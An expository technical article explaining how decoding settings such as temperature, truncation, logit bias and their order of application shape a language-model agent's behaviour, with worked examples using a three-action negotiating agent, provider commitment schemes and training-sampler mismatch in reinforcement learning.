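# Decoding and sampling settings as part of an AI agent's policy

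## How a model's scores become an agent's behaviour

Given some text, a large language model assigns a score to every word or word fragment that could come next. A separate step, called decoding, uses those scores to pick one. The same model can write quite different things under different decoding settings, which include temperature, top-p and a random seed. An AI agent is a program that receives its situation as text and writes text that other software carries out as actions. When a language model drives the agent, the decoding settings help determine whether it accepts an offer, which tool it calls and how often it refuses. A claim such as "this agent runs policy P" therefore has to specify the decoding settings as well as the model. People who deal with the agent usually see neither the scores nor the settings, and checking such a claim requires some concepts from probability theory and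 a few from cryptography.

### From scores to a token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size of that vocabulary at the order of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each step the model compresses its context, meaning all the text so far, into one long vector, and takes the inner product of that vector with another vector that belongs to each token. The resulting number is the token's logit. Logits can take any real value, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

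p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Suppose an agent receives an offer and must answer with a single token: accept, counter or refuse. If the three logits are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The difference of 1.79 between accept and refuse is the natural logarithm of the odds between them, 6 to 1.

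Real negotiating agents have more to decide than the three-token agent does. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 language-model agents negotiate a price with a simulated counterpart. In each round the agent chose Offer, Accept or Reject and wrote a message, and an offer also included a price. The three-token agent leaves out the price and the message and has an unrealistically small vocabulary, but its one-token answers keep the arithmetic simple. Temperature acts on the logits at every position, as *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how language models pick numbers, points out. When the temperature changes, one therefore has to recompute the probability of a longer answer position by position, because rescaling the answer's overall probability gives the wrong figure.

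The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the agent's base distribution at this point, meaning the next-token probabilities that the model's weights and context produce at temperature 1, with nothing removed or added. "Base" here does not refer to base models, which have only been pretrained. A chat model also has a base distribution, the one its weights produce after further training.

An exponential is never zero, so apart from rounding, the base distribution gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, however poorly the token fits the context. The distribution's support, meaning the set of outputs with probability above zero, is therefore the whole vocabulary. If an agent cannot produce some output, the cause is a later step, not the weights.

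Aboulalaâ separates two operations that lead from the distribution to one token. The first transforms the probabilities, and the second makes a single random draw from the result. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after the transformation, the draw has a 60% chance of picking the first. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) studies the transformation by itself, treating temperature, truncation and related methods as functions that take one probability distribution over the vocabulary and return another. The sampler is the whole procedure that turns the model's scores into a chosen token, including every setting applied on the way. If the transformation leaves the probabilities unchanged, the sampler draws from the base distribution.

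### From tokens to a trajectory

The chosen token joins the context, the model computes new scores, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If the first token of an answer has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.8 given the first, the pair has probability 0.4.

Small effects per token compound quickly under this rule. Aboulalaâ considers a case where implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step. The probability that a 500-token text contains none of them is then 0.97 to the power 500, or about one in four million.

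An agent runs the model in a loop. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) breaks one round of this loop into steps. A template inserts the latest observation into a prompt. The model writes a completion under a generation configuration, such as a temperature and a top-k value. A parser then extracts an action from the completion. If it finds no valid action, it returns a failure symbol and the agent uses a fallback, such as doing nothing. The environment responds with a new observation. The parser can extract the same action from many texts, so the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that yield it.

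The resulting series of observations and actions is a trajectory. Its probability is again a product, this time of the agent's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Decoding settings change only the agent's factors, but they do so in every round. If a setting lowers the chance of refusing from 0.1 to 0.05 for each of three consecutive offers, the chance of refusing all three falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8,000. The setting also has an indirect effect, because an agent that refuses less often ends up in different conversations.

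In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the agent's history. Writers on language agents differ on what the policy includes. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies it with the model's internal parameters. *DORA Explorer* (2026), on how such agents explore, writes it as a function of the parameters and the temperature. Dilkes and colleagues include the model, the generation configuration, the prompt template and the parser. The served policy is the broadest of these, mapping an agent's context to the probabilities of its final outputs after all settings and selection steps. A counterpart in a negotiation deals only with the served policy.

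### Where the settings act

Between the context and the final output there are five places where a setting can intervene.

1. The prompt, and the reasoning effort (a control on how much working the model writes before its answer), alter the context from which the model computes its scores.
2. Logit bias adds a fixed amount to the scores of chosen tokens, and temperature stretches or shrinks the gaps between all scores.
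3. Masks give some tokens probability zero: constrained decoding masks tokens that would break a required format, while truncation (top-k, top-p, min-p) masks tokens that rank too low.
4. The random draw picks one of the remaining tokens; a seed can make the draw repeatable, and speculative decoding speeds up the work by having a cheaper model propose tokens for the main model to check.
5. Best-of-n selection waits for n finished outputs and passes on the one that some scoring rule rates highest.

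Real software interleaves the second and third of these. The documentation of vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, lists the steps in this order: allowed tokens, banned words, logit bias, repetition penalties, temperature, min-p, top-k and top-p, and finally the draw. Some steps can be swapped without changing the result. A fixed mask and a logit bias can go in either order, because the mask sets a logit to minus infinity and no finite bias can raise it. The position of top-p matters, because the set of tokens it keeps depends on their probabilities when it is applied. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking the work of companies that run models, describes a sampler that applies top-p before temperature, the reverse of vLLM's order. Given identical settings, one engine could keep a token that the other removes, so the settings define a sampler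 only if their order is also stated.

vLLM has another habit that bears on what an outsider can learn. Some interfaces return log-probabilities along with the text, one figure per token. By default vLLM computes these from the original logits, before bias, penalties, temperature or truncation. A client who reads them sees the base distribution even if the sampler drew from something else.

Clients can't always choose the sampling settings. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* requires them to remove temperature and top-p from a request whenever the reasoning effort is anything other than "none", and two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not offer "none". In these cases, OpenAI chooses the rule that turns scores into tokens.

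### How far apart two policies are

Two measures are useful for describing how much a setting changes behaviour. Let P be the negotiating agent's base distribution: accept 0.6, counter 0.3, refuse 0.1. Let Q be its distribution under a setting that makes it more likely to close a deal: accept 0.7, counter 0.25, refuse 0.05.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a finite list of outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

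TV(P, Q) = ½ (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10

Switching from P to Q changes the probability of any event in a single decision by at most ten percentage points, and the probability of acceptance changes by the full ten.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how fast the difference becomes visible. Each action an observer sees is evidence for one distribution over the other, and the logarithm of the ratio Q(x)/P(x) gives its weight. An acceptance counts 0.154 in favour of Q, a refusal 0.693 in favour of P. The KL divergence is the average weight per action when the actions really come from Q:

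KL(Q‖P) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.0277

Evidence of 100 to 1 corresponds to a total weight of ln 100, or about 4.6. At 0.0277 per action, an observer needs about 166 independent actions on average to reach that total.

Distributions at the same total variation distance from P can have different KL divergences from it. Take a third distribution R in which the agent never refuses and the other two answers share the freed probability in proportion, giving 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Its total variation distance from P is also 0.10, but its KL divergence from P is ln(10/9), about 0.105, so about 44 decisions are enough to tell R from P. A direct calculation supports this, since an agent following P would get through 44 offers without refusing only about 1% of the time. KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. If the agent follows P while someone claims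 that it follows R, the first refusal disproves the claim, and KL(P‖R) is infinite. KL divergence is infinite whenever the first distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the second.

KL divergence is also convenient for agents because it adds up along a trajectory. Over ten offers, each with the P and Q above, the total is 0.277. Total variation distance does not add in this way, but it never exceeds the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). The probability of any event over the ten offers therefore differs by at most about 0.37 between P and Q.

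### Providers, verifiers and commitments

These measures require knowing P. Often one party runs the model and another has to trust what it reports. Karvonen and colleagues call the first party the provider and the second the verifier. The verifier wants to confirm that the outputs came from a stated specification, which covers the model's architecture and weights, its numerical precision, the temperature, top-p and top-k values, and the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could depart from such a specification to save money: routing requests to a smaller model, storing weights in coarser number formats, cutting the context short, using a cheaper system prompt or a lower reasoning budget, or returning a cached answer to a similar question. Song notes that if a provider does any of these only occasionally, the verifier cannot detect it from the visible text alone.

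A specification is of little use to the verifier if the provider can revise it afterwards, so the provider publishes a commitment to it. To make one, the provider writes the specification into a file, appends a random string called a salt, and runs the result through a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value. The provider then publishes that value, the hash. Finding a second file with the same hash is computationally infeasible, so the provider cannot swap the contents later, and the hash by itself does not reveal them. The salt protects contents that are easy to guess. Without it, an observer who knew everything in the file except a temperature between 0 and 2, given to one decimal place, could hash all 21 candidates and see which one matched. Later the provider can open the commitment by revealing the file and salt, or keep it closed and supply a cryptographic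 proof about the contents. The verifier still needs separate evidence that the provider's machines followed the specification.

Designers of such schemes differ on what belongs in the file. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing scheme, the provider first commits to a reference model. In *Sable* (2026), the statement that a verifier checks also contains a decoding policy, consisting of a temperature, a maximum length and the tokens that end an output. Song has the provider commit to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule together. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) adds the version of the proving software and the revision of the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens.

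Three questions about any setting underlie these differences. Does it change the distribution of the agent's outputs? If a provider calls it harmless, can anyone prove that for every model and context, or only measure it on a sample of prompts? Must the provider commit to it before the agent acts? Commitment matters because a provider could otherwise choose a temperature afterwards to fit what the agent did. For example, an agent that follows P has about a 0.6% chance of accepting ten offers in a row, but a provider that had never committed to a temperature could name one at which such a run would not be unusual.

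## Why the sampler belongs to the policy

It is tempting to think of an agent's policy as something stored in its weights, and of the decoding settings as a detail of operation. The case for counting the sampler as part of the policy rests on three premises:

1. The people and programs that deal with an agent meet only its outputs.
2. The probabilities of those outputs depend on the weights and the sampler together.
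3. The outputs do not always reveal which of the two is responsible for a given behaviour.

An agent's policy is the composition of its weights and its sampler, the whole path from context through scores to a chosen output. With the same logits, the negotiating agent refuses 10% of offers at temperature 1 and about 2% at temperature 0.5, so the weights alone don't determine its behaviour. If the policy were only the weights, with the sampler as a separate layer on top, two agents with the same weights would have the same policy even if their refusal rates were very different. Two agents that behave identically could also have different policies, because an engineer can move the boundary between weights and sampler without changing the probability of any output.

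The argument depends on what the word "policy" is used for. A researcher who wants to know what a model learned in training has good reason to study the weights alone. Anyone who has to deal with the agent, or check a claim about what it does, needs to consider the served policy, which includes the sampler.

### Moving temperature and bias into the weights

The third premise has a short proof. Write h for the vector that summarises the context, W for the output layer's matrix, with one row per token, and b for a vector of fixed offsets, which is zero in many models. The logits are z = Wh + b. Temperature T divides every logit by T before the softmax, and

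z/T = (W/T)h + b/T

A model with output layer W/T and offsets b/T, sampled at temperature 1, therefore gives each token the same probability as the original model sampled at temperature T. The output layer comes last, so nothing earlier in the computation changes. Since the two versions assign the same next-token probabilities in every context, by the product rule they also assign the same probability to every complete text and every trajectory.

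For the negotiating agent, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits and so squares their exponentials, from 6, 3 and 1 to 36, 9 and 1. The probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. An engineer who doubles the output layer's parameters and leaves the temperature at 1 gets the same probabilities.

A logit bias can be folded into the final layer just as easily. Adding a vector β to the logits gives Wh + (b + β), which is the same model with different offsets. If the engine applies bias before temperature, as vLLM does, the combined layer has weights W/T and offsets (b + β)/T.

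Many smaller models use one matrix both to read tokens and to score them, so dividing that matrix by T would also change the input. An engineer can instead rescale the normalisation step just before the output layer. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, put a temperature of 1.2 into the weights of a two-billion-parameter model this way, by dividing the scale of its final normalisation by 1.2. The logits shrank by that factor to within 0.5%, and the model's entropy (the average of −ln p, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability) rose from 0.30 to 0.40.

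Multiplying the output layer's weights W, its bias b and the temperature T by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged, so one can infer at most the ratio of the output layer to the temperature from a model's outputs. "Temperature 1" is a convention relative to one set of weights, and two different models at temperature 0.7 need not be equally random.

The equivalence fails at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the top token, because no finite weights can reproduce that behavior exactly. Log-probabilities can also distinguish the two models if the interface returns the values from before temperature is applied, as vLLM does by default. The values for accept then correspond to probabilities of 0.6 for the original model and 0.78 for the modified one, although both accept 78% of the time.

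Top-p can't be folded into the output layer this way. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.85 and the agent's probabilities are 0.6 for accept, 0.3 for counter and 0.1 for refuse, top-p keeps accept and counter and removes refuse. If a terrible offer changes those probabilities to 0.05, 0.25 and 0.7, top-p keeps refuse and counter and removes accept. A fixed offset that eliminated refusals in the first case would also eliminate them in the second, where refusing is the most likely answer. Softmax also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so no finite change to the output layer can reproduce the removal of tokens. A provider could get close by training a model to imitate its own truncated outputs, but that requires new training rather than a direct calculation on the existing weights. The third premise still holds,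 because it claims only that outputs sometimes don't distinguish the effects of the weights from those of the sampler, and temperature and bias are enough to show that.

### Temperature as noise

A sceptic who accepts the algebra might still say that temperature only adds noise to a choice the model has already made, and for some purposes that is fair. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requests temperature 0 for a test in which each question has exactly one correct answer, because sampling there adds variance and no information.

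Agents rarely face such questions, and the description puts the randomness in the wrong place. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that randomness enters only when a token is drawn. At temperatures below 1, reshaping the probabilities before the draw usually makes the agent less random.

The most probable action can also depend on the temperature, which is a bigger problem for the sceptic. Suppose the agent opens its reply with "Deal" with probability 0.4, "Sorry" with probability 0.3 or "Unfortunately" with probability 0.3, and the last two both lead to a refusal. At temperature 1 it refuses 60% of the time. At temperature 0 it always accepts, because "Deal" is the most probable first token. Refusal becomes the more likely action once the temperature rises above about 0.42. If sampling only added noise to one underlying choice, lowering the temperature would reveal that choice, but here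 it's unclear whether that choice is to accept or to refuse.

A higher temperature also doesn't make a model sample from the distribution a user requests. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can draw numbers from a requested distribution. Its experiments varied temperature from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1 and top-k from 10 to no limit, one at a time. For a uniform distribution, the statistical tests rejected the model's draws at every setting. For a bell curve, the best p-value was about 7 in 100 million, at temperature 1.8, and the draws still failed at temperatures up to 10.

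### When the learner has the wrong policy

The sampler can change how likely each answer is, so training software can't assume its effect is noise that will average out. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one, and a learner adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers, and the learner separately computes each token's probability, usually from the plain softmax at temperature 1. If the engine used top-p 0.95, the learner's probabilities come from a different policy than the one that generated the answers.

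The standard correction for learning from another policy's outputs is the importance ratio, which divides a token's probability under the learner's policy by its probability under the sampler. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training failures, lists sampling settings among the mismatches between trainer and engine that cause problems. If the assumed temperature or top-p differs from the actual one, the ratio is invalid.

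Wang and colleagues worked out which way such a mismatch pushes the model. Let π be the base distribution and μ the sampler's. They call μ sharper than π if the ratio μ/π is at least as high for the more probable of any two tokens, and flatter if it is at least as high for the less probable one. For the negotiating agent:

| Sampler | accept | counter | refuse | Ratios μ/π | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
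| Base distribution | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1, 1, 1 | exact |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.30, 0.65, 0.22 | sharper |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.11, 1.11, 0 | sharper |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.79, 1.11, 1.93 | flatter |

Top-k, top-p and min-p always make the model's distribution sharper, whether used alone or in sequence. A temperature above 1 followed by truncation produces a distribution that is neither sharper nor flatter than the original, because the ratio of a token's new probability to its original one rises towards the rarer tokens, then drops to zero for those that truncation removes.

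The learner weights each answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward in its group. Suppose all the advantages are too high by a constant c. Under exact sampling, where μ equals π, the error cancels on average. Otherwise it moves the logits by an average of ηc(μ − π), where η is the step size. With the top-2 sampler, the logit rises by 0.067ηc for accept and 0.033ηc for counter, and falls by 0.1ηc for refuse. The base distribution moves towards the truncated one, and its entropy falls by about 0.026ηc. If c is negative, the logits and entropy move in the opposite direction.

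The "sign law" in the paper's title generalises this example. Under any sharper sampler, a positive constant lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. Under a flatter sampler, these effects are reversed. The proof covers small steps in a simplified setting where every context has its own logits.

Such a constant arises unintentionally. Advantages within a group sum to zero over answers, but common training losses weight each token equally, and wrong answers tend to be longer. If a correct answer of 1,000 tokens has advantage +0.5 and a wrong one of 2,000 tokens has −0.5, the average per token is −1/6. Under a sharper sampler, this negative average pushes entropy up. Wrong answers also pass through contexts where the model is less certain, which pushes entropy up further. This second effect does not depend on the constant, and it grows as entropy rises.

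The experiments support this. Wang and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. Entropy rose by about 0.012 per step when they counted answers over the length limit as failures. Leaving those answers out of the loss made the net advantage positive, and entropy fell by about 0.009 per step. Under exact sampling, entropy barely changed with either rule. At temperature 1.2, which flattens the sampling distribution, entropy fell under the first rule and rose under the second. In longer runs that counted over-length answers as failures, accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to zero within 50 steps.

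A larger test used a reasoning model with nine billion parameters. All runs started from step 20 of an earlier run without any correction, where held-out accuracy was 78.7%, and continued for ten steps:

- With truncated sampling and no correction, accuracy fell to 75.3%.
- Setting the net advantage to zero gave 83.5%, a gain of 8.2 points over the uncorrected run.
- Giving the learner the truncated distribution gave 84.2%, a gain of 8.8 points before rounding.
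- With exact sampling, accuracy was 84.0% without the net-advantage correction and 84.2% with it.

That last comparison links the harm to the mismatch, since a correction that helped training in general should have helped there too. The size of the gains is less certain. Each figure is an average of four runs, and the 95% interval for the 8.8-point gain is 2.6 to 15.1. Part of each gain may be recovery from damage done in the first 20 steps. In longer runs of the smaller model, zeroing the net advantage only delayed the rise in entropy by 17 or 18 steps.

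Importance ratios barely helped, leaving 98% of the drift. The three-token agent shows why. Under top-2 sampling, the ratio is 0.9 for both accept and counter, so it shrinks the drift by a tenth but keeps its direction. Reweighting the sampled tokens cannot replace the refusals that the sampler never drew. If the learner uses vLLM's default log-probabilities, which ignore truncation, the ratio is 1 and corrects nothing.

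The more thorough fix gives the learner the sampler's own policy. The engine records the set S of tokens that survived truncation at each position, and the learner applies the same mask and rescales:

ln π_S(y) = ln π(y) − ln π(S)

Here π(S) is the total probability of the surviving tokens. DeepSeek used this replay of the sampling mask to train its V3.2 model. Wang and colleagues prove that the rescaling removes all the first-order drift from truncation. In their runs, they recomputed the mask from the learner's logits instead of replaying it. About 0.06% of the sampled tokens fell outside the recomputed set because the engine and learner do arithmetic slightly differently. For temperature, the learner divides its logits by T, the same operation that moves temperature into the output layer.

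Matching the sampling settings does not remove every difference between engine and learner. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) split this gap into two parts in *Stale but Stable*. One comes from outdated weights and the other from implementation, which can remain even when the weights are identical. They switched top-p off in their experiments because their analysis requires the sampler to keep every token that the learner might choose. Their benchmark score still fell from about 0.34 to 0.14 when the engine received new weights only every eight steps, which they associate with growing mismatch between the two policies.

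Truncation during training may sometimes help, however. In *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write code and evaluated every version with the same decoder. After 150 million generated tokens, estimated success was 18.3% for the model trained on the full vocabulary, 21.5% with top-k 10 and 23.4% with top-k 20. They used a form of importance ratio, the correction that did little for Wang and colleagues. The ranking is tentative, with three runs per setting and standard deviations of up to 2.6 points. Still, the results suggest that a narrower sampler can help when the token budget for training is small, and that the choice of sampler in training affects the resulting weights.

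Outsiders often can't tell which sampler was used in training. In the part of their survey meant to measure common practice, Wang and colleagues examined 105 reports and recipes, and 50 did not disclose the training sampler. Of the 55 that did, seven involved training with an uncorrected mismatch.

### Who chooses the settings

Temperature and top-p arrive with each request, so one could also object that they are inputs from the caller and that an agent is a family of policies, one for each combination of settings. This view is mathematically compatible with the composed policy, because fixing the settings selects one member of the family. But anyone who says "this agent runs policy P" is describing a single member, and so has to state the settings.

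The family has also been shrinking, because providers now fix many of these settings. Kimi, the model platform of the Chinese company Moonshot, lists certain parameters as fixed in its current documentation and returns an error if a request uses any other value. A May 2026 version of the page listed temperature as unmodifiable for the K2.6 model and fixed top-p at 0.95, so callers could not obtain K2.6's untruncated distribution through that interface.

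Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values return an error. Developers can still adjust the effort level. LiteLLM, software that passes requests to many providers, documents an error for any non-default temperature or top-p with the preceding model, Claude Fable 5.1.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejects temperature, as developers have reported, but only at some reasoning efforts. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* and the guide for GPT-6, temperature and top-p work only at a reasoning effort of "none", which is GPT-5.4's default. Requests for log-probabilities are limited in the same way, and using any of the three at another effort produces an error. This would explain why *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) records 460 calls to GPT-5-series models at temperature 0.7 without an error. A developer's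 forum post, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, adds that GPT-5.5 has a different default effort, so a request that sets temperature but not effort works on GPT-5.4 and fails on GPT-5.5.

Some services accept a sampling setting and discard it without returning an error that would tell the caller it did not apply. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface, documents that it silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7 and that the request still succeeds. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same treatment for that model. DeepSeek's documentation, as quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), states that such parameters cause no error and have no effect on its reasoning model. *Wrong and More Confident* also reports sending GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5.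 The model sampled at its internal default and the request returned no error, although a direct call to OpenAI would have returned one.

Even routes to the same model can handle temperature differently. APIYI, a reseller, reports from its own tests that the official routes to GPT-6 Astra reject the temperature parameter, while an unofficial route it sells accepts but ignores it.

Researchers cannot always hold sampling settings constant across models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* counts 33 of 205 catalogued models without temperature control. Most of the 33 reject the parameter and some ignore it, and the paper flags their results so that others can exclude them. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested temperature 0.5 for every model, but Kimi K2.5's documentation lists its temperature as fixed, and the gateway that relayed the requests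 did not report the value it applied.

A caller's log records requests, so the policy can change while the log stays the same. For example, OpenRouter ignored one of its two effort parameters on Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026, when it began passing the value to Anthropic. An agent that had been sending "low" in that parameter then started running at low effort, although its weights and requests had not changed.

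## Temperature, truncation and logit bias

Temperature, logit bias and repetition penalties change the relative odds of tokens, while truncation gives some tokens zero probability. For example, an agent will still refuse now and then if a setting only lowers the odds of refusing, but it will never refuse if the sampler removes the refusal token.

### Changing the odds

A temperature of T raises each base probability p(v) to the power 1/T and rescales the results:

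p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T)

Temperature T changes the odds between two tokens from r to 1 in the base distribution to r^(1/T) to 1. At temperature 2, for example, the negotiating agent's odds of accept over refuse fall from 6 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. Temperature 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and any other temperature changes it unless all the tokens in the support are equally likely.

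As T approaches zero, the odds of the top token over every other token grow without bound. At temperature 0.1, the agent prefers accept to counter by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. In the limit, the sampler always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Software can't divide by zero, so it usually switches to greedy decoding at "temperature 0". As T grows very large, all tokens become equally likely.

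A logit bias of β multiplies a token's odds against every unbiased token by e^β. A bias of +1 on refuse multiplies its odds by about 2.72, so the agent's probabilities become 0.512 for accept, 0.256 for counter and 0.232 for refuse. Accept is still twice as likely as counter, because a bias changes only the odds between pairs that include a biased token. Giving every token the same bias has no effect. A finite bias can't remove a token from the support, but a bias of −100 effectively does, since it multiplies the odds by about 4 × 10^−44.

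Repetition penalties make the bias depend on the text so far. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has already appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each appearance. Suppose the software includes the agent's earlier answers when it applies a presence penalty of 0.5. After one acceptance, the probabilities for the next offer are 0.476, 0.393 and 0.131, so the agent is more likely to refuse even if the offer is the same. Neither penalty has any effect when it is set to zero or when no token has appeared before.

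A third kind of penalty divides a repeated token's logit by θ if the logit is positive and multiplies it by θ if it is negative, so θ = 1 has no effect. Unlike the other settings, it depends on the absolute size of the logits. The agent's logits are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, so a penalty of 1.2 on refuse does nothing, because its logit is 0. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the base distribution unchanged, but the same penalty then lowers the logit of refuse from 5 to 4.17 and its probability from 0.10 to 0.046. Computing the effect of this penalty therefore requires the logits, not just the base distribution.

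### Removing tokens

Truncation divides the probability of each surviving token by their total, p(S), so the odds between survivors stay the same. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, define the common methods by the test a token has to pass:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. It has no effect if k is at least the size of the vocabulary.
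- Top-p keeps top-ranked tokens until their combined probability reaches p. It has no effect at p = 1.
- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a fraction m as probable as the top token. It has no effect at m = 0.
- Epsilon-sampling keeps tokens whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

A top-p of 0.8 removes the token "refuse" and renormalizes the probabilities to 0.667, 0.333 and 0. A min-p of 0.2 does the same, since its threshold is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. At a min-p of 0.1, the threshold is 0.06 and all three tokens remain.

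The total variation distance between the base and truncated distributions is the removed probability, 1 − p(S), and the KL divergence of the truncated distribution from the base is −ln p(S). Top-p therefore changes the probability of any event by at most 1 − p at each token. The bound is much weaker for longer texts, because the sampler can't produce any text that contains a removed token. With top-p 0.95, up to 64% of 20-token texts sampled from the base policy could contain at least one token that truncation would have removed.

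The table shows how some of these settings affect the agent. It also gives the chance that the agent refuses at least once in 20 independent decisions, which is 1 − (1 − q)^20, where q is the probability of refusing in any one decision.

| Setting | accept | counter | refuse | Odds, accept to refuse | At least one refusal in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 6 | 0.88 |
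| Temperature 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | 36 | 0.36 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 | 2.4 | 0.99 |
| Bias of +1 on refuse | 0.512 | 0.256 | 0.232 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

In a single decision, the agent refuses 2% of the time at temperature 0.5 and never at top-p 0.8, which is a small difference. Over 20 decisions, the agent at temperature 0.5 has more than a one-in-three chance of refusing at least once, while the agent at top-p 0.8 still never refuses.

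### The order of operations

Suppose a configuration file specifies temperature 2 and top-p 0.85. An engine that truncates first removes "refuse", and the temperature then gives "accept" a probability of 0.586 and "counter" 0.414. An engine that applies temperature first gives "accept" and "counter" a combined probability of 0.807. This is below 0.85, so top-p keeps "refuse" as well, and the agent refuses 19% of offers.

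A min-p threshold of m applied after temperature T keeps the same tokens as a threshold of m^T applied before it, so a min-p of 0.2 after temperature 2 is equivalent to 0.04 before. The order doesn't matter for top-k, because temperature never changes the ranking, but it does change the effect of a logit bias. At temperature 0.5, a bias of +1 on refuse gives a refusal rate of 14% if the engine adds it before dividing by T, and 6% if it adds it afterwards.

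By default, llama.cpp, an engine widely used on personal computers, truncates before applying temperature, unlike vLLM. La Rosa (2026) tested both orders for top-p and min-p in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* and found that reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. However, accuracy can miss differences in behavior, since two agents can score the same on a benchmark even if one can refuse and the other can't.

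### Token-level and sequence-level temperature

Temperature rescales the probabilities at every token, so sampling at a temperature of 0.5 differs from squaring the probability of each whole answer and rescaling once.

Suppose the first token of an agent's answer determines whether it refuses a request (probability 0.6) or accepts it (0.4). The agent can word the refusal in two equally likely ways and the acceptance in only one, so the three complete answers have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. When it is applied to each token, the refusal rate rises from 60% to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. When it is applied to complete answers, the refusal rate falls to (0.3² + 0.3²) / (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4²), or 53%.

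In general, with α = 1/T, the two rules give an answer x the probabilities

token-level: p(x)^α / (Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ)

sequence-level: p(x)^α / Z

Each Zₜ rescales one token's distribution and depends on the tokens before it, whereas Z is the same for all answers. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the rules give the same distribution only if the product of the Zₜ is the same for every possible answer. In the example, the product is 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26 for answers that begin with A and 0.52 × 1 = 0.52 for the one that begins with B.

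*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives the sequence-level rule from the token-level one by correcting for what may follow each token. In this example, the correction multiplies each token's weight by the sum of the squared probabilities of its endings. A's weight of 0.36 is multiplied by 0.5, and B's weight of 0.16 by 1. The two rules are the same at the last token because nothing follows it. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the correction favours tokens whose continuations are more concentrated.

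Sampling exactly from the sequence-level distribution, also called the power distribution, would require a sum over all possible texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) approximates this sampling with an algorithm that writes a draft, then repeatedly picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to the probabilities of the two versions. With α = 4, this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

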